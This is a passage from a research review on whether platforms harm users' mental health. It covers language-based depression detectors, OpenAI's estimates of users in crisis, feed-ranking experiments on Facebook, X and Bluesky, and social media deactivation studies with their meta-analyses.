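A company that holds billions of posts might prefer to infer people's moods from those posts rather than survey them. The oldest way to do this is to count words, treating "love" as a sign of good feeling and "hate" as a sign of bad feeling. Facebook's emotional contagion experiment used this method.

Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, tested whether the emotion words people use online track what they feel. In four studies, young adults reported their feelings throughout the day, and the researchers compared these reports with the participants' words on Facebook. Neither predicted the other. When the researchers simulated much larger datasets, statistically significant relationships appeared, but three of the six models showed a relationship in the wrong direction, with happier words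 going with worse moods or the reverse. More data would therefore have made the results statistically significant without making the method more accurate.

When human judges rated how emotional the same posts were, their ratings did predict how the writers felt, so the posts contained information about mood that the word counts had missed. A program that took account of whole sentences might do better.

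### Detecting depression from language

Many programs now try to detect depression from what people write or say. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies that had checked such programs against a questionnaire or a diagnosis, and found an average accuracy of 80 per cent. That figure is probably too high, because the review used the best-performing model from each study. Accuracy is also a poor guide when few of the people tested are ill. One study in the review (de Hond, 2024) tested a program on emails from 4,070 cancer patients, 127 of whom had depression. The program was right 92.5 per cent of the time but found only 13 per cent of the depressed patients. Labelling every patient as not depressed would have been right about 97 per cent of the time.

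Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the success rates among ill people and among healthy people, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The pooled balanced accuracy was 71 per cent.

How researchers collected the text affected accuracy more than the type of program did. Accuracy was 84 per cent for structured clinical interviews and 70 per cent for conversations between patients and therapists, though only two studies covered these conversations. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) gives a reason to discount the interview results: the people interviewed usually already have a rating from a clinician or questionnaire, so the program largely duplicates what is known. In earlier work on therapy transcripts, features of the conversation correlated with severity at 0.45 or less.

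Fisher and colleagues left out studies based only on social media posts. In many of these, someone had read the posts and judged which writers were depressed, so a program that agreed with the labels had only learned to reproduce that person's judgement. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, were stricter and accepted only clinicians' diagnoses or PHQ-9 scores as labels. The correlation between prediction and label averaged 0.69 when the label was a diagnosis and 0.50 when it was a questionnaire score. Some of the programs' apparent error may therefore be error in the questionnaires.

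Recent language models can assess mental health very well from interviews that cover the relevant symptoms. *The MADRS Pipeline* (2026) describes a system that rates interviews from clinical trials on a standard scale normally completed by clinicians. Its total scores correlated with the experts' at 0.87. Unlike everyday conversations with a chatbot, those interviews follow a guide that takes the patient through each symptom.

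Analysing people's language can sometimes detect depression that a questionnaire misses. *Deep learning for detecting depression in individuals with and without alexithymia*, a study from January 2026, compared eight language models with a self-report scale, using clinicians' ratings as the standard. It reports the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen depressed person above a randomly chosen person who is not depressed. The models scored between 0.83 and 0.89 and the self-report scale scored 0.79, though for several of the models the difference could be due to chance. Among people with alexithymia, who have trouble recognising and describing their own feelings, the self-report scale scored 0.35, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

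How good a detector looks also depends on the measure. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a review from October 2026, covers a study by Shin and colleagues in which language models read personal diaries. Without extra training, a model reached a balanced accuracy of 84 per cent and caught 93 per cent of the cases of depression. After extra training, overall accuracy was 90 per cent, but by Fisher and colleagues' figures that version caught only 64 per cent of cases, which puts its balanced accuracy at about 80 per cent. A clinic that wanted to miss as few cases as possible would choose the first model, while one with few appointments might choose the second.

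*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) states its conclusion in its title. If that is generally true, the mental health of a company's users could appear to change just because the company switched to a new rating model.

### Who the detectors fail

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) studied 868 American Facebook users who had completed the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. Half were Black and half White, matched by age and gender. A program trained on White users' posts predicted other White users' scores with a correlation of 0.39, but the correlation for Black users was only 0.13. It was also 0.13 for Black users when the program was trained on Black users' posts. Frequent use of "I" and "me", which earlier research had firmly linked to depression, was associated with higher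 scores only among White users.

Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in features they did not examine, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replies that Facebook is very public, and that people who face prejudice have good reason to talk about mental illness elsewhere. Private conversations with a chatbot might therefore give different results, but there is little evidence either way. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) notes that most fairness checks have looked at systems that use audio, and few have looked at those that read only text.

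Phone sensors seem to do worse than text. They record where someone goes, when they unlock the screen and roughly how long they sleep. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a 2026 review, mentions accuracies above 90 per cent for detecting anxiety in some studies, but the median study had about 60 participants and only 2 per cent tested their program on outside data. Adler and colleagues tried to detect depression in 650 people across the United States, and their best model had an AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It did no better than guessing for Black participants, and its AUC was 0.46 for people with family incomes below $20,000.

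Adler and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the same behaviour can mean different things for different people. Younger people use their phones more, so a program that treats heavy use as a warning sign can rank a healthy 20-year-old as more at risk than a depressed 70-year-old. *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, published in 2021, had already reported a similar failure with location data.

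Comparing each person with their own past should help with this, and it is closer to what researchers need to learn whether a product changes its users. But Fisher and colleagues warn that a program that can tell who is depressed may not be able to tell who is getting worse. In *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety*, a 2026 study of mostly healthy people, phone data only modestly improved predictions based on each person's symptoms at the start.

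### How many chatbot users are in crisis?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), the best-known attempt to measure distress from text at scale, estimates the percentage of users who show signs of a crisis in a given week. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, so even a small percentage represents a very large number of people.

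| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users appear in more than one row, and the share of messages in the suicide row also includes less explicit signs. OpenAI produced the estimates by writing detailed guides to each kind of conversation, asking outside experts to review them, and running a detection system on real traffic to find matching conversations. It calls the results an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. It did not publish the detection system's sensitivity or specificity.

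OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. This figure does not measure whether the users were ill. The agreement is also weaker than it sounds, because two clinicians who each labelled half the replies desirable at random would agree 50 per cent of the time.

A better check would compare people's conversations with their answers to a questionnaire. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) does this for volunteers in the United States, Britain and Canada who donated their ChatGPT histories and completed the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire. A language model labelled 6,639 of their conversations as being about mental health, but the researchers treat such labels as exploratory and do not use them to classify individuals.

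### Why rare conditions produce false alarms

Even a very good detector can produce mostly false alarms when the condition it detects is rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 users are in crisis, a rate of 0.1 per cent, and that the detector has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent. It correctly flags 90 of the 100 users in crisis, but it also flags 1 per cent of the other 99,900, which is 999 people. Only about 8 per cent of its 1,089 alarms are correct. For half of its alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 99.91 per cent.

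If only 8 per cent of alarms are correct, an alarm may still justify showing someone a helpline number, but it would be a bad reason to call the police.

The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's estimates. If 0.07 per cent is the share of users the system flagged, its specificity must be well above 99 per cent, because at 99 per cent it would have flagged about 1 per cent of users. But even if it wrongly flagged only 5 healthy users in every 10,000, most of the 7 users it flagged in every 10,000 would be false alarms. OpenAI accepts that it must tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. The system will also miss people, since someone can be manic without mentioning it to ChatGPT. The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone's mental health worse, because people may turn to it when they are already in distress.

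A detector this poor at identifying individuals can still be good at comparing large groups. Suppose a company randomly gives one million users a new version of its chatbot and leaves another million on the old one, and the new version doubles the true rate of crisis from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The detector from the example would flag about 10,890 people in the old group and 11,780 in the new one, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The company could conclude that the new version was harming people, though it could not tell which users had been harmed.

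This comparison works only if false alarms are equally common in both groups. A chatbot that encourages people to talk about their feelings would set off more alarms even if nobody felt worse, and one that changed the subject would set off fewer. The comparison would also become unreliable if the company started training its chatbot to reduce the number of alarms.

### Harms that no diagnosis covers

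CFG's *Why we turn to AI systems*, a 2026 essay from a European think tank, argues against using diagnoses as the test of harm. By the time a person meets the criteria for depression or addiction, the essay argues, the causes may have been affecting them for months or years. Losing the ability to concentrate, becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot or letting it take over one's decisions can all do damage long before a diagnosis. Depression also has many causes, including genes, family and money, so a company can always blame the others. CFG wants regulators to ask whether a particular feature acts on a mechanism known to lead to harm. It also wants to protect what it calls cognitive integrity, meaning people's capacity to direct their own attention, decisions and emotions.

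Experiments largely avoid the part of this objection that concerns cut-offs, because they compare average scores. A rise in the average PHQ-9 score from 4 to 5 counts even if nobody reaches the cut-off of 10. The harder part is that the questionnaires may measure the wrong things. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, a researcher who had used only the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 would have missed the loss of control that people were willing to pay to prevent. Those questionnaires would also miss harm to a user's friends, who never fill them in.

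The reply is that courts and regulators have to set a threshold for harm. Under the European Union's ban on manipulative AI, for example, someone has to decide which harms are significant. CFG concedes that diagnostic criteria are convenient because they supply the thresholds and measurable outcomes that regulation needs. Researchers need them too, because a team that measures attention, autonomy and friendship in a dozen ways and decides afterwards which measures matter will nearly always find some harm.

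New measures could meet both needs, but researchers would have to test them in the same way as the old ones. It is still unclear what the existing scales for "problematic" media use measure. Parry and colleagues found that they correlate with logged use at only 0.25. That may be because the scales capture a loss of control that has little to do with hours of use, or because they do not measure anything very well. The correlation alone is not enough to tell which.

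## Do feed algorithms change users' moods?

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts from their news feeds to see whether this would change what they wrote. Simulations of recommender systems have to assume that a feed can change the people who read it, and this experiment tested that on real users.

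### The emotional contagion experiment

A program labelled a post positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and negative if it contained at least one from a negative list. Facebook hid positive posts from some users and negative posts from others. Each time a user loaded the feed, each post of the targeted kind had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being left out, depending on the user. The hidden posts stayed visible on friends' own pages. Each group had its own control group, which lost a similar share of posts chosen at random. The two groups needed separate controls because 47 per cent of posts contained a positive word and only 22 per cent a negative one, so hiding positive posts removed much more of the feed.

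Kramer and colleagues then counted the emotional words in people's own status updates. When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. When it hid negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. Status updates averaged about 40 words, so a fall of 0.1 points means one fewer positive word in about every 25 updates.

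Kramer and colleagues accept that the effects are small, but argue that they matter at Facebook's scale, because even the smallest would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. They also point out that people who saw fewer happy posts wrote slightly gloomier ones, which goes against the popular theory that other people's happy posts make us miserable by comparison.

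Hiding emotional posts had a clearer effect on how much people wrote. Users wrote 3.3 per cent fewer words when Facebook hid positive posts and 0.3 per cent fewer when it hid negative ones. So if Facebook wanted more activity in 2012, it had more reason to show people positive posts than negative ones.

Nobody asked the users how they felt, so it is uncertain whether anyone's mood changed. Kramer and colleagues defend word counts by citing earlier research in which these counts correlated with self-reported wellbeing. But Kross and colleagues later found that such counts do not track what Facebook users say they feel. Word counts also treat "happy" as positive in the phrase "not happy".

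Even if the study had counted emotional words perfectly, tact could also explain the results. Someone whose friends all seem to be having a bad week may hold back holiday photographs without feeling any worse. Kramer and colleagues argue that people were not simply copying their friends' words, because hiding negative posts also led people to use more positive words. But tact could explain that too, since people may feel freer to share good news when nobody else seems to be suffering. The experiment is good evidence that a feed affects what people post, but weak evidence that it affects how they feel.

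The users did not know they were taking part. Kramer and colleagues wrote that everyone had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened an account. Many researchers and journalists disagreed. *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the book *Bit by Bit*, reports critics' objections that Facebook had obtained no consent beyond its standard terms of service and that the study had received no meaningful outside ethical review. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that the study fell outside its review programme because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, replied in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects. He nevertheless expressed concern that the company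 might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out.

### What Twitter's ranking made readers feel

Researchers without access to a platform's servers can ask volunteers to install a browser extension that records or rearranges their feeds. Milli, Carroll and colleagues used one to audit Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. For each person they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked participants which emotions each tweet's author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

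The ranked tweets expressed much more anger than the chronological ones (0.47 SD), and more sadness and anxiety. They also made readers angrier (0.27 SD), and slightly sadder (0.09 SD) and more anxious (0.12 SD). For political tweets, the effect on readers' anger was 0.37 SD. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make readers feel better, because companies test how well their rankings retain users, and pleasant feeds ought to bring people back. Readers did feel happier (0.12 SD), but the ranking had also selected tweets that provoked stronger negative feelings.

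Readers wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall (0.06 SD), but they wanted the ranked political tweets less (0.18 SD). Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking kept people on the platform longer than a chronological feed did, so for political tweets, at least, it held people's attention without showing them what they said they wanted.

Milli and colleagues also tested a third timeline, using the ten tweets out of about twenty that each reader had most wanted to see. It made readers happier and less angry, sad and anxious than Twitter's ranking did. This is less impressive than it sounds, because people rated their feelings and their wishes together and would naturally want more of what had just pleased them. The new timeline was also less hostile, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Readers saw fewer attacks on their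 own side and about as many on their opponents.

These effects are not comparable to the 0.06 SD that can matter for a whole population's wellbeing, although they look large next to it. Milli and colleagues measured reactions to single tweets, relative to the spread of reactions to tweets in the chronological timeline. An angry reaction to one tweet may be gone a few tweets later. People on an ordinary visit can also scroll past a tweet that they would have to stop and think about in a survey.

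### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed people's feeds as they used them. In the summer of 2024, during the American presidential campaign, 1,256 people used X on a computer for ten days with a browser extension installed. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party, and flagged posts that contained at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for one group and added extra ones for another. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds were not changed.

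Now and then a slider appeared in the feed, asking people how angry, sad, calm or excited they felt on a scale from 0 to 100. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the results:

| Change to the feed | Anger | Sadness | Warmth towards the other party, day after the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | −5.1 points | −3.7 points | +2.1 degrees |
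| More hostile posts | +5.1 points | +4.4 points | −2.5 degrees |

All of these differences are statistically significant. Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt. On the slider, 0 meant "none at all" and 25 meant "a little", so five points is a fifth of the way from no anger to a little anger.

The day after the study, Piccardi and colleagues also asked people how often they had felt various emotions while reading social media over the past week. The groups' answers did not differ significantly. The anger and sadness had apparently passed, although the change in people's feelings about the other party lasted at least a day.

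Where the slider appeared may explain this. The group that saw more hostile posts got it in the next available position after an inserted post, while the group that saw fewer got it at the point where the control group would have just scrolled past a hostile post. Both comparisons therefore largely measured how reading or not reading a single hostile post affected people's feelings seconds later. This would also explain why the two effects on anger were about the same size, even though the extension removed 91 per cent of hostile posts from one group's feeds and raised the other group's exposure by only 23 per cent.

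The participants don't seem to have guessed what the researchers expected of them. Three-quarters noticed no effect on their use of X, and the others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. Reposts, likes and time spent on X did not change significantly with the calmer feed. The researchers have released the tool's code, and the University of Washington's *Study shows feed reordering can lower partisan hostility without removing posts* (2026) mentions mental health among the outcomes others could use it to improve.

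### Five alternative rankings

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) measured wellbeing over a longer period, in 9,386 American adults who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer between September 2024 and February 2025. Researchers entered a competition to propose better ways of ranking feeds, and the organisers tested three of the entries and two rankings of their own. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a server, which returned it either unchanged or altered by one of the five rankings.

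The registration *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024) lists mental health first among its primary outcomes. The researchers measured it with the WHO-5 wellbeing questionnaire, which people filled in when they joined, in the week before the November election and in the week before the January inauguration. The researchers also combined into one index questions about recent experiences on the three platforms, such as whether people had learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection or seen something that affected them badly.

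| Ranking | What it did | Wellbeing (SD) | Experience on the platforms (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity, reasoning and similar qualities | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | +0.003 | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | +0.013 | −0.064 |
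| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | −0.013 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added stories from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.016 | −0.068 |
| All five together | | −0.003 | −0.038 |

Stray and colleagues found that none of the effects on wellbeing differed significantly from zero, or between men and women, Democrats and Republicans, or White participants and others. The combined estimate has a standard error of 0.019, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to +0.03 SD. The experiment was therefore large enough to rule out an average effect as large as the 0.09 SD that Allcott and colleagues found, on a different index, when they paid people to use social media less.

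The registration also lists negative emotions as a primary outcome. To measure them, the extension sometimes showed people a question in the feed about whether reading the platform that day had made them feel angry, sad or disgusted. The altered feeds did not significantly change the answers. But there were only 2,297 answers, and the margin of error was so wide that the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Piccardi and colleagues found.

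The rankings made people's experience of the platforms slightly worse, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which added posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, that people dislike having their assumptions contradicted, and that the new posts may have pushed out ones they valued. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's own summary, adds that they had little chance to test the rankings on users first. Yet hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 SD, and Add News was one of the two rankings that clearly reduced it.

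The wellbeing result applies to a small part of people's social media use. Participants averaged about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser where the extension worked, but just over half said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media in total. The extension didn't work on their phones. For someone who spent 90 minutes a day on social media, it altered less than a tenth of what they saw. If the effect on wellbeing grew in proportion to the time affected, which is a crude assumption, these results would be compatible with an effect of 0.3 SD from changing all 90 minutes.

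Stray and colleagues expect that polarisation would fall further if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. The ranking would reach people's phones, users who became less hostile would share less hostile material, and journalists and politicians would adapt to what it rewarded. These changes could also enlarge any effect on wellbeing, but the direction is unclear, because wellbeing did not change and people's experience of the platforms got worse.

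### Chronological feeds and Bluesky

A chronological feed is the obvious alternative to ranking by engagement. Before the 2020 American election, Meta and a group of academics gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds, and in related experiments they reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources. Stray and colleagues report that none of these changes affected polarisation or other political attitudes. Milli and colleagues note that the chronological-feed experiment measured attitudes between two weeks and three months after the change. The published results concern politics, so they do not show whether anyone felt calmer. Reading fewer infuriating posts might well make people less irritable without changing how they vote.

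The social network Bluesky lets anyone design a feed, so Brady and colleagues (2026) could build the engagement ranking themselves for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. They randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One copied the big platforms' engagement ranking, one was chronological, and one limited toxic posts and posts from very frequent users while favouring constructive posts. Reviewers at the journal *Nature* examined the plan before the study began, which made it harder for the researchers to choose their outcome measures after seeing the results.

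The engagement feed contained 8 to 15 per cent more negative emotional content and 3 to 11 per cent less positive emotional content than the chronological feed. After the election it contained up to 79 per cent more moral outrage. The weekly surveys covered people's enjoyment of Bluesky and their views of both parties, but not their general mood. After the election, people on the engagement feed enjoyed Bluesky less, while those on the redesigned feed enjoyed it at least as much as those on the chronological one. Yet Brady and colleagues found that people rated individual posts in the redesigned feed as slightly less enjoyable. Reactions to single posts, which the Twitter audit measured, are therefore an unreliable guide to how people feel about a whole feed.

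### From a moment's anger to a lasting mood

Together, the Twitter audit and the X experiment are good evidence that ranking by engagement can make people angrier as they read. In the audit, the ranking selected angrier tweets, and in the experiment, people felt angrier after seeing hostile posts. The evidence for a lasting effect is much weaker. In the X experiment, the anger was gone by the next day, and in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, months of altered feeds made no measurable difference to wellbeing.

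These results can all be true, because the WHO-5 has no question about anger. Someone could spend five irritable minutes on X every evening without sleeping worse or losing interest in life. That would still be bad for them, like an unpleasant commute, but not a mental health problem.

One reason for caution is that a week of changed feeds can't reveal a slow decline. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge lasted six months, but the new rankings started at different times, so most people had been reading altered feeds for only three or four months when they last answered the wellbeing questions. Of the 16,823 people who completed the first survey, 3,739 completed the last. People dropped out at similar rates under every ranking, which helps keep the comparison between groups fair, but the results may not hold for people who leave such studies early.

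The political setting probably made the effects on anger larger than they would usually be. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. A third of the posts participants saw were about politics or social issues, and about one post in ten was hostile enough to be flagged. The experiment would have changed far less in the feed of someone who uses X to follow football. The Twitter audit found similar effects on anger in February 2023, well away from a presidential election, so the election campaign can't be the whole explanation. But in a commentary quoted by EurekAlert!, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that what was true of Twitter four years ago might not be relevant to X today.

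Asking for consent can make the sample in this kind of research less representative. Facebook could draw its sample from everyone who used the site in English. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge had to approach more than 250,000 people, and fewer than 4 per cent of those who completed the screening survey ended up in the study. People who let researchers rearrange their feeds for a small payment may be more or less troubled by social media than those who refuse.

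These experiments also all changed only a small share of users' feeds, while everyone else's stayed the same. Even participants given a chronological feed saw posts by people who had learned to write for an engagement ranking. If that ranking has made a whole platform angrier over the years, the experiments would miss this platform-wide change because all their participants have been exposed to it.

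The browser extensions could assess posts only by their text, and in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge photographs and videos without captions kept their original positions in the feed. The three studies that used extensions recruited only adults, and none covered TikTok. Their results therefore provide very little evidence about a fifteen-year-old watching short videos on a phone.

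## Does leaving social media make people feel better?

Deactivation experiments change more of a person's social media use than experiments that reorder a feed. Researchers randomly choose some people to stop using a platform for a set time and compare them with people who carry on. On average, those who leave feel slightly better. In the largest experiment, the gain was about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Pooled results from smaller experiments mostly range from zero to a quarter of a standard deviation, and researchers disagree sharply about how to interpret them.

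### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, one on each platform, run before the 2020 American election. Academics worked on them with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms. The academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

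Meta recruited people by placing invitations at the top of their feeds (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025, working-paper version). It invited 10.6 million Facebook users, of whom 673,388 clicked and 43,249 enrolled and agreed to leave Facebook for $25 a week. The main analysis covers the 19,857 who then completed the first survey and had been using Facebook for at least 15 minutes a day. The Instagram experiment had 15,585 such participants.

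The researchers randomly offered 27 per cent of participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and the other 73 per cent $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks. The experiment therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Because everyone left for at least a week, both groups knew the study was about leaving, which made it less likely that one group would answer differently just to please the researchers. After the election, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

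Some people in the six-week group logged back in. On a typical day, 15 to 20 per cent of the group used the platform, compared with about 90 per cent of the control group. The researchers adjusted for this to estimate the effect of staying away completely.

Leaving Facebook improved the combined index of the three feelings by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001). The Instagram result looks significant on its own (*p* = 0.016), but the study had 61 main outcomes, mostly political, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. Correcting for this raises the Instagram value to 0.139, above the 0.05 threshold set in advance.

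The average effect is equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Allcott and colleagues compare it with psychological treatments such as mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy, which improved wellbeing by an average of 0.27 SD in a pooled analysis of 419 trials. Leaving Facebook had about 22 per cent of that effect, and leaving Instagram about 15 per cent. The control groups' mood fell by 0.07 to 0.09 SD around the election, and leaving either platform offset more than half of that. But the benefit was not significantly larger for people who were more involved in politics, so there is no clear sign that election news was responsible.

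Leaving Facebook seemed to benefit mainly people aged 35 and over. Among people who left Instagram, women aged 18 to 24 gained the most (0.111 SD), and no other group's gain was clearly different from zero. The researchers label these comparisons exploratory because they had not planned them before the study. They also tried several other ways of dividing the sample, and the difference between the four Instagram groups was not quite significant (*p* = 0.062). The result for young women fits a common worry about Instagram, but another experiment would have to confirm it.

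### What people did instead

About a quarter of the participants let the researchers track their phones. Leaving Facebook cut their time on the Facebook app by 37 minutes a day but their total time on apps by only 9 minutes. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, all of which they spent on other apps. Use of TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat, Twitter and web browsers rose by a few minutes each.

So the improvement probably owes little to time outdoors or seeing friends, at least for Instagram. It more likely comes from a difference between these platforms and whatever replaced them. The experiment is also weak evidence about life without social media, since a person who swaps Instagram for TikTok is still looking at an algorithmically ranked feed. Allcott and Gentzkow (2025) suggest in a newspaper article about the results, *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?*, that blocking more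 apps might have had a larger effect.

An earlier experiment, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019), reached a different conclusion about how people use the time they save. Researchers paid a random group of Facebook users $102 to leave for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, while the control group stayed. Leaving improved wellbeing by 0.09 SD and freed an hour a day. People reported spending less time on other online activities too, and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Participants estimated these times themselves, and people estimate their media use badly. The pandemic also gave people fewer places to go in the autumn of 2020, when the later experiment took place.

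The difference between 0.09 and 0.06 SD is well within the margin of error of the 2018 experiment, which had 1,661 participants. The experiment's surveys showed a clear gain in wellbeing, but the gain measured through replies to brief daily text messages was too small to distinguish from chance.

People who left Facebook in 2018 also knew less about the news, by 0.19 standard deviations, though their political views were less polarised. About 80 per cent agreed that leaving had been good for them, but people who had left still wanted to be paid substantial sums to stay away for another month. Several weeks later, they were using the Facebook app 22 per cent less than the control group. Allcott and colleagues leave open whether the survey answers or the sums people asked for are the better guide to what Facebook is worth to its users.

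### Project Mercury

Meta also ran its own deactivation study, which became widely known through a lawsuit by American school districts against it and other social media companies. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes the court filing, whose unredacted version appeared in November 2025. According to the filing, Meta scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on a project code-named Mercury. They found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Morris, in *Allegations against Meta*, adds that the project began in 2019 and was also meant to cover polarisation and news habits.

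The school districts allege that Meta then ended the work and dismissed the findings internally, saying that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted them. They quote one employee who insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another who compared keeping quiet to how tobacco companies behaved. They also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

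Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the lawsuit was based on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". Firstpost reports that Stone also pointed to a journalist's caveat that the published account relied on context from the plaintiffs. The underlying documents were not public at the time. Meta had asked the court to strike them from the record, though Stone said the company objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal.

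The press accounts don't give Project Mercury's sample size or effect size or describe its control group, so it can't improve on the estimates from published experiments. Meta's worry about the media narrative is scientifically reasonable, because people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it and answer accordingly. But participants in the 2020 election experiment had read the same news, and Meta's researchers co-authored that study.

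### Why the pooled results disagree

Researchers have also run dozens of smaller experiments in which people give up social media or cut down. A meta-analysis combines the results of such experiments into an average, usually giving more weight to more precise studies. In the 2024 meta-analysis *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health*, the psychologist Chris Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found that using less social media had an average benefit of 0.088 SD, which was not statistically significant. He concluded that the experiments undermined the claim that cutting down would improve mental health. Jané reproduced the average from Ferguson's data in *A Statistical Interrogation of “The Case for Causality, Part 1”* (2024).

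Others have reached more favourable conclusions. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, pooled 32 trials with 5,544 people and found a small but significant benefit. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (2025), which covers ten trials that measured depression, and *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a June 2026 preprint covering 35 studies, also found small but significant benefits. By contrast, *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025), published in *Scientific Reports*, analysed ten studies of giving up social media completely. It found little effect in either direction, as Brown (2025) reported in the magazine *Reason*.

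In the table, a positive number means that people were better off with less social media.

| Analysis | Studies | Outcome | Average effect (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson, as reproduced by Jané | 27 | Many kinds combined | 0.09 | −0.03 to 0.21 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 | Wellbeing, including symptoms | 0.17 | 0.08 to 0.27 |
| *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* | 10 | Depression | 0.25 | 0.10 to 0.41 |
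| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35 | Depression | 0.22 | 0.12 to 0.32 |
| | | Anxiety | 0.19 | 0.05 to 0.34 |
| | | Wellbeing | 0.36 | 0.10 to 0.63 |

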